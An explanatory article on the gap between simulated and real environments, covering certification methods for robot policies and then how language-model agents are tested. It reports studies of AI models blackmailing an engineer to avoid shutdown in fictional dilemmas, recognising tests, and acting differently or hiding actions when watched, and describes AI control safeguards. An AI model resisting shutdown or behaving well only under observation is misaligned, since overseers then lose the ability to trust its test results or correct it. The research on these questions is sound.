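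Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has direct evidence of what training on a test can do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in tests. Each test gave the model a fictional dilemma in which it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The sizes of the training sets are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

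| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests greatly improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The model trained on the advice examples, which were very different from the tests, did best overall on an older version of the audit.

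Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

Their difference from the test only partly explains why the advice examples worked. As a last step in producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many sets of training examples and compared their scores on the tests. Even the advice examples were therefore chosen partly for their test scores, so the audit is better evidence of general improvement than the 1% rate.

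According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original misalignment test. The test can still catch a return of the old behaviour, but it can't show which of these models is safest.

### Sharing only part of the check

Developers can share the safety limits without sharing the simulator. The delivery robot would train with the 2% limit in its own simulator, and the engineers would check it against the same limit in theirs. The robot then learns what the engineers want to prevent without learning to exploit their model. This doesn't prevent every rejection, because the robot will still propose the bridge if its own simulator underestimates the risk.

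Another option is to keep one model out of training. *E2E-Fly* (2026) trains drone policies in one simulator, VisFly, and runs them unchanged in another, AirSim, to find simulator-specific problems before a real flight. *PrimeSim* (2026) trains a robot policy inside a learned model and measures its success both there and in a separate simulator, which shows how much of the improvement carries over. For a fair comparison, the scoring has to stay the same. *UniLab* runs each policy for 100 episodes in both simulators with the reward settings from its training, so a change in score comes from the simulator.

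*Agentic Real2Sim* (2026) trains a policy only on real demonstrations, then compares how well the policy performs on six real tasks and on simulated copies of them. Because the policy never trained in the simulated copies, it can't have learned to exploit them.

A held-out model is independent only until developers start acting on its results. If they retrain after every failure until the policy passes, they are using the held-out model to choose the policy, and they need another model for the final check.

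*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) bases a statistical guarantee on this separation. Its method samples many environments, such as days with different winds for a drone, and divides them into a training set and a verification set. If engineers could measure a finished policy's chance of success exactly on 149 verification days, they could be 95% confident that its chance of success would fall below the lowest measured value on at most 2% of future days. In practice, they have only a limited number of flights from each day, so the method calculates a lower bound for each day and accounts for the chance that some bounds are wrong. Engineers can also ignore a few of the worst days, which raises the guaranteed performance but also the share of future days on which the policy may fall short of it.

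The same sampled environments can be used to train an agent and to calculate a valid guarantee, with none held out, if the mathematics accounts for both uses. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calculates its guarantee from the environments it uses to find the policy. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) also accounts for the optimisation in its bound. With 100 sampled environments, it guarantees an average success rate of at least 82.2% in new ones, with 99% confidence. An ordinary test score doesn't account for this reuse, and even these guarantees assume that future environments come from the same distribution as the sample.

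Fresh trials in the real environment are the best evidence for the final test because they don't depend on either model, but they are expensive. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that runs a small number of matched trials in simulation and on the real robot, estimates the simulator's bias from the differences, and uses that estimate to correct a much larger set of simulated trials. To reach similar precision, this method needs 20 to 25% fewer real trials than using real trials alone.

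The real trials also have to be new. *Physical AI* warns that developers may describe a policy as trained only in simulation even though they used real data to tune the simulator or pick the best version of the policy. If they picked the version that did best in 50 real trials, those 50 can't also serve as its final test.

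## What makes a guarantee hold in the real world?

A worst-case certificate holds in the real environment if the assurance model covers that environment, but no calculation inside the model can show that it does. Engineers often check this with hardware trials. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* pairs each controller with a range of starting states in which the chance of failure is, with a chosen confidence, below a chosen limit. The limit applies to scenarios drawn from a simulator, but controllers with larger verified ranges also coped better on a physical cart and quadrotor. This hardware result is useful evidence, though it doesn't follow from the certificate.

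To extend a guarantee to the real environment, engineers have to add a limit on how wrong the model can be, data from the real environment, or a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. Each of these depends on its own assumption.

### The trilemma

Suppose engineers want to check a plan, a fixed list of commands, before a robot carries it out. They have a simulator and a few measurements from the real robot, each recording a state, a command and the state that followed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, study what the engineers can prove from this. The proof takes the form of a tube, a set of possible positions for each moment of the plan. If the tube contains the robot's real path and stays clear of every obstacle, the plan is safe.

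Ideally, the tube would contain the robot's path in every environment that fits the measurements, be narrow enough to be useful, and require no assumptions about the simulator's error in places the engineers haven't measured. Huang and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can achieve all three once the plan takes the robot into such a place. They call this a trilemma.

To see why, write the real next state as the simulator's prediction plus an error r(z), where z is the current state and command together. Choose any smooth error function r₀ that fits the measurements, and follow the plan under it until the robot reaches a point z* with no measurements nearby. Let φ be a smooth bump that equals 1 at z* and drops to 0 before it reaches any measurement or any other point on the path. Now define two possible worlds, which differ only in the robot's sideways position after z*:

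r⁺ = r₀ + aφ and r⁻ = r₀ − aφ.

The bump is zero at every measurement, so both worlds would have produced the same data, and a deterministic method returns the same tube for both. But the robot's next position differs by 2a between the two worlds, so a tube that contains both positions must be at least 2a wide. Nothing in the data limits a, so no finite tube is correct in every world that fits the data. A method that is guaranteed to be correct in all of them must return either an infinitely wide tube or no tube at all.

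If the error is assumed to be smooth, with known limits on its size and slope, the necessary width is finite but not zero. The bump has to be gentle, which limits a, but later movements can magnify the difference. If each step doubles it, 1 centimetre becomes 8 centimetres after three steps. Measurements closer to z* reduce the necessary width because they leave room only for a smaller bump. Huang and colleagues examined 64 cases with a simulated vehicle. The theorem's minimum for the tube's half-width was positive in every case, but never more than about 4 centimetres. A minimum that small would rule out few plans by itself, and knowing how smooth the error is remains the harder problem.

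### Using a limit on the error

Huang and colleagues' own method, ForeReach, requires engineers to supply a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit L on how fast the error can change as the state or command changes. Each measurement then also limits the error elsewhere. If engineers measured an error of eᵢ at the point zᵢ, to within σ, the error at any other point z satisfies

eᵢ − σ − L|z − zᵢ| ≤ r(z) ≤ eᵢ + σ + L|z − zᵢ|.

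(ForeReach allows a separate limit for each part of the state and command.)

Suppose a robot's error is how much further it travels than the simulator predicts. This error depends only on the robot's speed and changes by at most 2 centimetres for each metre per second. Engineers can measure the error to within 1 centimetre, and they measure 3 centimetres at 2 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the error must then be between −4 and 10 centimetres. If they also measure an error of 5 centimetres at 4 metres per second, the range narrows to between 2 and 8 centimetres.

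ForeReach adds this range to the simulator's prediction at every step of the plan. It issues a certificate only if the entire resulting tube avoids the obstacles and stays within the region where the engineers say L applies.

Data can show that L is wrong. If the second measurement had been 10 centimetres instead of 5, the two errors would differ by 7 centimetres. L allows a difference of 4 and the measurement errors another 2, so either L or the stated accuracy must be wrong.

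But data can't show that L is right everywhere, for the same reason as in the trilemma. The error function could have a steep, narrow bump between two measurements, where the error changes faster than L allows, and every measured value would stay the same. More measurements leave smaller gaps, but a finite number always leaves some. L therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as equations of motion with known ranges for mass and friction.

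Huang and colleagues compare six kinds of assumption that engineers might use instead. They ask whether measurements like these could show each assumption to be false, and whether it would, if true, support a guarantee away from the data. Only two kinds pass both tests. One is that the error is a linear function of the state and command plus a constant, and the other is that the error has a Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz bound is the weaker assumption, because every linear error has one. The common assumption that future situations come from the same distribution as past ones fails both tests. It covers situations drawn at random, but someone may choose a plan that goes somewhere new.

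### ForeReach's results

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on a simple moving point and on a vehicle whose state has six variables. Some plans stayed in a corridor with many measurements, and others left it. One of the methods they compared, global calibration, calculates the simulator's error on the data and assumes the error is no larger anywhere else.

For the moving point, global calibration certified every plan that left the corridor. None of its tubes contained the real path, and half of the plans it certified were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of these plans, but 99.8% of the safe plans inside the corridor.

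The vehicle's results show why the location of the data matters.

| Measurements | Safe corridor plans that ForeReach certified | Plans outside the corridor whose real path stayed in global calibration's tube |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49% | 42% |
| 400 | 98% | 4.5% |

All the extra measurements came from the corridor. The tube from global calibration became narrower, although the engineers had learned nothing about the places along the other plans' routes.

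The same pattern appeared with 20-step plans from a learned policy. ForeReach left 5% of the plans uncertified in the quarter closest to the data and 96% in the farthest quarter. With the number of measurements fixed at 400, taking them where the policy tended to go raised the share of safe plans certified from 70% to 97%.

In these experiments, the researchers could calculate a correct L because the "real" system was also a simulation and they knew its equations. Engineers with a physical robot would have to allow for more uncertainty. When Huang and colleagues calculated L for vehicle parameters anywhere within 5% of their design values, ForeReach certified 99% of the safe corridor plans. Widening the range to 20% lowered this to 87%. Neither range produced a false certificate.

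The guarantee failed when L was wrong. In one test, the researchers supplied an L about 32 times too small. None of the measurements contradicted it, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle. When they halved L again, the measurements exposed the mistake in only 9 of 140 conditions.

### Learning from a policy already in use

If a safe policy is already running in the real environment, its records can help engineers check a new one. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method called Dejavu that uses these records and makes no assumption about the simulator's accuracy.

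Suppose a robot's current policy takes the bridge on 20% of trips and the road on the rest. Engineers have trained a new policy that would take the bridge on 40%, and they want to know how often the robot would fall under the new policy without running it. They can count each past bridge trip twice, since 40% is twice 20%, and each past road trip as three quarters of a trip, since 60% is three quarters of 80%. If the real chance of a fall is 3% on the bridge and zero on the road, 1,000 past trips will include about 200 bridge crossings and 6 falls. Counting those falls twice gives 12 per 1,000, or 1.2%, which matches the new policy's true rate (40% of 3%).

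On longer tasks, the weight at step t is the product of the ratios up to that step,

ρₜ = Π π̃(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where π is the current policy and π̃ the new one. Multiplying each recorded cost by its weight gives, on average, the new policy's cost in the real environment. The formula contains no transition probabilities, so the engineers don't need a model of the environment to use it.

The weights work only if the current policy sometimes takes each action the new one might take. If the robot has never crossed the bridge, reweighting its road trips gives no evidence about the bridge. The weights can also become enormous. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 13,800, and a single trip could then dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the weights. Tangri and Calliess also train each new policy to stay close to the current one, so the cap rarely matters,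 but this means the robot has to improve in small steps.

Dejavu is consistent with the trilemma because it allows a small chance of error and uses complete trips by a policy that already visits the places the new policy would go.

### Testing by betting

An average from past trips is only an estimate, so Dejavu also calculates an upper bound on the new policy's cost. The calculation works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets before each trip that its cost will be below the limit. If the average cost is really at or above the limit, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches £20, the engineers can approve the policy with at most a 5% risk of error.

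In the simplest case, the engineers count falls directly and the limit is 2%. A gambler who bets the maximum multiplies the money by 1/0.98 after each safe trip and loses everything after a fall. Reaching £20 takes 149 safe trips, as in the earlier crossing test. A gambler who bets about half as much gains 1% after each safe trip and keeps 51% of the money after a fall. This gambler needs 302 safe trips to reach £20, but one fall no longer ends the test.

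The engineers can check the total after every trip and stop once it is high enough. In an ordinary test with a fixed number of trips, checking early and stopping when the results looked good would raise the risk of error.

### One error budget for all updates

Developers who keep updating a robot will run many tests, and the risks add up. Dejavu sets a total risk α for the robot's whole lifetime and divides it among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are.

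With this rule alone, later tests would become very demanding. The twentieth would get 1/420 of the total α, so if α is 7.5%, the gambler would have to turn £1 into £5,600.

Dejavu avoids much of this by reusing a test's share of the risk in later tests whenever the test approves a policy. If the policy is safe, the approval wasn't a mistake, so that share of the risk is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and a later mistake can't make it fail again. In an unbroken run of approvals, each test's share approaches 65% of the total instead of shrinking towards zero.

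When a test rejects a policy, Dejavu reuses the recorded trips to test the next policy. The guarantee holds only if developers don't use those trips or the test results to train or choose new policies. They also have to set the shares of risk before collecting the trips.

Tangri and Calliess use an α of 7.5% and allow another 2.5% for the chance that the first policy is unsafe. The chance that they ever deploy a policy that exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%, however many updates they make.

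### What does a better simulator change?

In Dejavu, the simulator only produces candidates. A poor simulator produces policies that fail the test or barely meet the limit, which makes them expensive to approve. Let s be the gap between the limit and the new policy's expected cost, and let σ² be the variance of the weighted costs. When the variance is the main difficulty, the number of trips needed is roughly proportional to

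ln(1/α′) × σ²/s²,

where α′ is the test's share of the risk. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the data. A policy that exceeds the limit has a negative gap, so it can pass only by the kind of error that the budget already covers.

Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma to show how large a gap a simulator of known accuracy can ensure. If the simulator's accuracy is unknown, the guarantee still holds, but developers can't predict how many trips they will need.

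### Dejavu's benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess ran Dejavu 20 times on each of three tasks. The "real" environment was a second simulator, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. In every task, each step that breaks the safety rule adds a penalty of 1, and later penalties count for slightly less.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Cost limit | Training simulator | "Real" environment | Average "real" steps used |
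|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 metres per second | 5 | Motor gain of 1 | Motor gain of 1.1 to 1.3 | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard | 8 | Motor gain of 1, no delay | Motor gain of 1.1 to 1.3, one-step delay | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 50% of the time | Moves succeed 30 to 40% of the time | 0.80 million |

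Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. One of those, an older method that also tests each policy before deployment, barely improved on the first policy. Another, SPiDR, penalises disagreement between simulators. It needs no real data for training, but the researchers had to tune its penalty separately for each task, using trial runs in the "real" environment. A method that trained directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often broke the limit.

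Each run used about 9,600 episodes of HalfCheetahVelocity, each 1,000 steps long, and collecting that much data would be a serious obstacle for a physical robot. Twenty runs are also too few to check a 10% limit closely, because a method with a true failure rate of 20% would still stay within the limit, failing in two or fewer runs, about 21% of the time.

The guarantee also assumes that the cap on the weights never applies, in which case the weights average 1. After capping, they averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks, so the assumption was false and the test could underestimate costs. Tangri and Calliess give a formula for the largest possible underestimate. If those averages held at every step, the formula would give about 20, 8 and 1.3, compared with cost limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. The true error was probably much smaller, because the formula assumes the highest possible cost wherever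 the cap removed weight. Separate evaluations of the deployed policies also supported their safety. The experiments are evidence that the method works in practice, but strictly speaking, the 10% guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### If the environment changes

Dejavu's guarantee also assumes that trips are independent and that the environment stays the same. Suppose the robot records 1,000 trips over the summer and the bridge then freezes. The engineers may still approve a policy that crosses the bridge more often, based on the summer trips, even though a fall is now more likely. The current policy may no longer be safe either.

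Tangri and Calliess leave changing environments to future work. If engineers know that the environment has changed, they can discard the old trips, check the current policy again and start a new record. Otherwise, they have to rely on monitoring, which may reveal the change only after several falls.

### Many hypotheses at once

Engineers can replace a single model of the environment with many hypotheses, each weighted by how well it explains the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to bound the chance that an action will cause harm. A guardrail could calculate the bound before each action and block the action if the bound is too high.

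Bengio and colleagues look for the worst case among hypotheses that are still plausible given the data. Averaging over the hypotheses is not cautious enough. If the chance of a fall is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average is 3%, which is too low if the truth is 5%. But taking the worst case over every conceivable hypothesis would block almost every action, since every action is disastrous under some hypothesis.

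The difficulty is deciding when it is safe to drop a hypothesis. Let h* be the true hypothesis, w₀(h*) its weight before any data, and wₜ(h*) its weight after t observations. Bayes' rule gives

w₀(h*) / wₜ(h*) = (average probability of the data over all hypotheses) / (probability of the data under h*),

where the average uses the starting weights. This ratio behaves like the gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value after the next observation is the same as its value now. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis always stays above δw₀(h*), and

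real chance of harm ≤ max of P(harm | h) over all h with wₜ(h) ≥ δw₀(h*).

The observations don't have to be independent, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

Suppose the robot's two hypotheses about the bridge, 1% and 5%, start with equal weight, and δ is 5%. The guardrail can discard a hypothesis when its weight falls below 2.5%. This happens to the 5% hypothesis after 89 crossings without a fall. The bound then drops from 5% to 1%, which is below the robot's 2% limit, so the robot may use the bridge.

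Nobody knows w₀(h*), because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Engineers have to guess it, and a lower guess makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally weighted hypotheses and the same δ, the guardrail would have to keep every hypothesis whose weight is at least 1 in 20 million.

The proof also needs the true hypothesis to be in the set, which is the coverage condition applied to weighted hypotheses. Suppose the real chance of a fall is 2.2%. Neither the 1% nor the 5% hypothesis is true, but 1% fits the data better, so the weight of the 5% hypothesis goes to zero in the long run. The guardrail then reports a bound of 1% for a bridge that exceeds the 2% limit, and more data reinforces the mistake.

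Adding hypotheses makes it more likely that the set includes the truth, but it also makes the calculation harder. For a rich set of hypotheses, engineers would have to approximate the weights, probably with a neural network, and the bound doesn't account for errors in that approximation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Bengio, proposes a similar approach for advanced AI in general. A system would need a world model, which describes how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier would produce a proof or a bound that anyone can check. The world model would have to include every safety-relevant effect, which is a form of the coverage condition.

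The proposal argues that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. The proposal also compares AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. A proof doesn't require test conditions to resemble later use, but its guarantee still depends on how closely the world model matches the world.

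Critics accept that formal methods work in closed, well-understood settings, but they doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the AI systems that cause the most concern. Supporters often argue that the work is urgent because of general-purpose systems that talk to people. Nobody knows how to write a model that covers every effect a conversation might have on a person, or a specification that separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Critics also complain that the approach lacks convincing demonstrations, and ask why a system with a real guarantee would need monitoring.

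Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being exact. An engineer may be able to prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. They suggest that we might show a virus can't infect people without simulating the whole body, by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Supporters agree that chatbots are a poor fit and propose starting with systems such as power grids and supply chains. They see monitoring as a backup in case the model is wrong, with a simpler controller ready to take over.

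The reply about monitoring is convincing, since a proof within a model and a check on the model serve different purposes. The reply about soundness answers only part of the objection. A loose limit is easier to satisfy than an exact prediction, but someone still has to know that the real system never exceeds it. The trilemma shows that measurements alone can't provide that knowledge. Some of it can come from physics and the design when the system is a machine, but there is no comparable source for the effects of a conversation.

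Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that developers usually build world models learned from data for prediction, and often leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal relationships that a safety argument needs. A model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how a car's safety would change if visibility got worse or a sensor became less reliable. Zou adds that the simulator, planner, run-time monitor and written safety case may each use a different idea of acceptable risk. A correct proof about one of them may then not apply to the others.

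### ARIA's change of aims

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this approach. In 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. Ammann, who directs the programme, revised these aims in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026.

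Ammann gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI risks, starting with cybersecurity.

Software is a promising place to start because its behaviour follows from its code and the hardware it runs on, both of which people designed. In HACMS, an earlier US defence research programme, testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood these attacks. But the work needed for such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software. Ammann expects AI agents to do much more of this work, while a small trusted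 program checks their proofs. People would then spend their time reviewing specifications and assumptions, since checking a proof doesn't show whether these describe the right system.

The programme still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027. For scientific models in fields such as climate and epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests the programme may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. This would be a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

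Ammann's reasons concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, so the revision isn't an admission that adequate world models are impossible. But the programme has chosen to start in the kind of setting where critics already expected formal methods to work. Verified software can stop an AI system from breaking into a computer through a bug that the proof rules out, but it doesn't guarantee how the AI will behave when it has legitimate access.

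## What does the mismatch mean for language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads text and acts by calling tools, which might search a database, edit a file or send a payment. It usually has legitimate access to the systems it could damage.

Developers train these agents on practice tasks and test them on others, so they face the same mismatches as robots. A language model may also recognise a test from its wording. Because developers replace the underlying model every few months, evidence about one model soon goes out of date.

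### Practice tasks and real requests

Robots are often checked against an assurance model that is more pessimistic than their simulator. Standard benchmarks for language-model agents, by contrast, tend to be as tidy as the training tasks, so an agent can pass them for the same reason that a robot passes a check built from its own training map. Liu and colleagues sort what the benchmarks and training tasks both leave out into their four gaps.

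| Gap | Training and standard tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clear requests, mostly in English | Typos, other languages, badly transcribed speech |
| Action | Clearly different tools | Overlapping tools, some with the same name |
| Transition | Every call works at once | Timeouts and incomplete results |
| Reward | Only the right answer counts | Delays and fees count too |

Liu and colleagues' main example is an observation gap. Suppose a user asks in Chinese for the weather in Beijing. The agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but the call fails because the agent writes the city's name in Chinese characters and the tool accepts only English. Liu and colleagues cite error rates from a study by Luo and others.

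| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Qwen3-Next-80B would rank above GPT-5 on an English test and below it on a Chinese one. Every model also did better in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo text is much scarcer. This may be because Igbo uses the Latin alphabet. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested newer agents and found that part of their losses in three languages with non-Latin scripts arose because names can take different forms in tool calls. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 held up best outside English. On tasks that test adaptability, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 73.0 in other languages and 75.6 in English. Agents with downloadable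 weights still did significantly worse in almost every language other than English.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured all four gaps. It tested 21 mostly small models on 199 tool-calling tasks, altered in 22 ways that were each based on a documented failure. Typos and rephrasing lowered accuracy by less than 5%, failed calls lowered it by about 30%, and misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40%.

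These figures depend on how researchers define the categories. Zhou and colleagues count misleading descriptions as a reward gap, although the agent reads them as text, like any other observation. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) grouped the problems differently and found that altered tool outputs did the most damage.

Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail in every transition test, so the losses they measured don't predict how much accuracy would fall in real use. If only 1% of first calls failed in real use, a 30% loss on those tasks would lower overall accuracy by about 0.3%.

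Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model on altered tasks, much as roboticists train across many random simulators. It did as well on clean tasks as a model with ordinary training (64.3% against 63.8%) and closed about 27% of the reward gap. It also closed about 27% of the gap for failed calls. This second result is more informative because the model had never seen a failed call in training, whereas its training had included the same kinds of alteration as the first test.

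### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that can distinguish a test from real use has what researchers call evaluation awareness. If it acts on the difference, its test results may not predict its behavior in real use. It might behave well in a test because it infers that someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing in the test has real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

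They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model from each developer did best in its family. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 with different transcripts, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best of those models scored below a simple human baseline.

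An AUROC also shows how misleading a test could be. Some cut-off on the score must flag tests more often than real use by at least

1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)),

which is 53 percentage points for an AUROC of 0.89. A model that behaved well above that cut-off and badly below it would misbehave at least 53 points more often in real use than in tests. Li and colleagues did not look for such behaviour. They measured only whether models can recognise a test when someone asks, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking doesn't reveal whether a model recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

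Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on one set of tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's testing, which describes such reasoning rising from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

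*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, from a 2026 Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise them, so a lack of mentions is not evidence that a model is unaware.

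### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments on covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. Models can take fewer of these actions when they reason about being tested, and more when that reasoning is removed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. The bias fell for almost every model when a note said the prompt was part of an evaluation.

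The note's effect also suggests that the models had not already silently assumed they were in a test, since the note would then have added no new information. The original measurement may therefore be sound, even though a more obvious test would have understated the bias.

Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they believed they were observed. When Knecht and colleagues added remarks about testing to the reasoning of models with downloadable weights, or removed such remarks, the models' answers changed only slightly.

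These studies cover different models and different kinds of behaviour, so they don't necessarily conflict. A developer can't assume that a new model will behave the same way in both settings. However, a model's recognising a test isn't proof that it is being deceptive.

Small differences in recognition can still produce large errors in the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.5% of tests and 4.5% of real situations. It would pass a 2% limit on misbehaviour, however many tests of the same kind it took.

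### Making tests more realistic

Researchers can make a test harder to recognise by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues checked how well this works. They had found that real transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most realistic to all six models they compared, and that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in realism scores. When they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model's identity still explained 8 to 11%, so a partly rewritten conversation may keep traces of its first author.

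They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models. They also offer a statistical correction, because a new model has no real conversations of its own before release, when developers most need the test.

Researchers can also leave the test as it is and steer the model, which means changing its internal activity while it runs so that it treats the test as real use. To check that steering works, one team trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code only when it detected that it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering towards real use made the model add these notes less often. The researchers knew how this model would behave in each setting because they had trained it to behave that way, but they don't know this for an ordinary model. In other experiments, the effects of steering have differed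 in size and even direction from one model to another.

### Assurance that doesn't trust the agent

A developer may have to justify a release with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Li and colleagues note that the main evidence in safety cases comes from evaluations. Evaluation awareness directly weakens an argument that the agent wouldn't cause harm, but an argument that it couldn't cause harm, whatever it chose to do, doesn't depend on predicting its behaviour.

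This second argument takes the worst case over agents as well as environments. AI control researchers similarly design safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working against its overseers.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (October 2026), Baheri and Wei put a filter between the agent and its tools and calculate a bound on the chance of irreversible harm during a task. The bound holds for every agent that acts only through the filter, so developers can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

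Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts about the environment, such as whether the agent can write to protected files. These facts form the state. The actions are types of tool call, plus a "halt" action that ends the task and hands control to a person. If V_k(s) is the worst-case chance of harm from state s with k calls left, then

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of [ max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′) ],

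where C(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for what happens next. The value is 1 in any harmful state and 0 after a halt. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' β assumed that the agent would take the safest action. Here the first maximum assumes that it takes the most dangerous action the filter permits.

Suppose a permitted call has at most a 4% chance of accidentally unlocking a protected folder. Once the folder is unlocked, another permitted call has at most a 50% chance of destroying it. The worst-case chance of harm is 2% over two calls, 4.9% over three and 8.2% over four. If the limit is 5%, a four-call task would fail the check. If the filter forbids the destructive call whenever the folder is unlocked, this risk disappears.

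### Learning the probabilities from ordinary logs

The sets of plausible probabilities come from logs of earlier agents. How often a call appears in these logs depends on how previous calls turned out, which can bias a simple average. Baheri and Wei therefore decide how many records to use for each state and action before looking at the logs, then use only the first records up to that number. If there are too few, they allow any probabilities for that call's possible outcomes.

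The margins can be wide. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes, and the engineers want 95% confidence overall. If a bad outcome occurred in 1% of 1,000 records, they have to allow for a true rate of up to about 7.4%. With 100,000 records, that limit falls to about 1.6%.

The certificate doesn't depend on how anyone trained the agent, but it has several other conditions.

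| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
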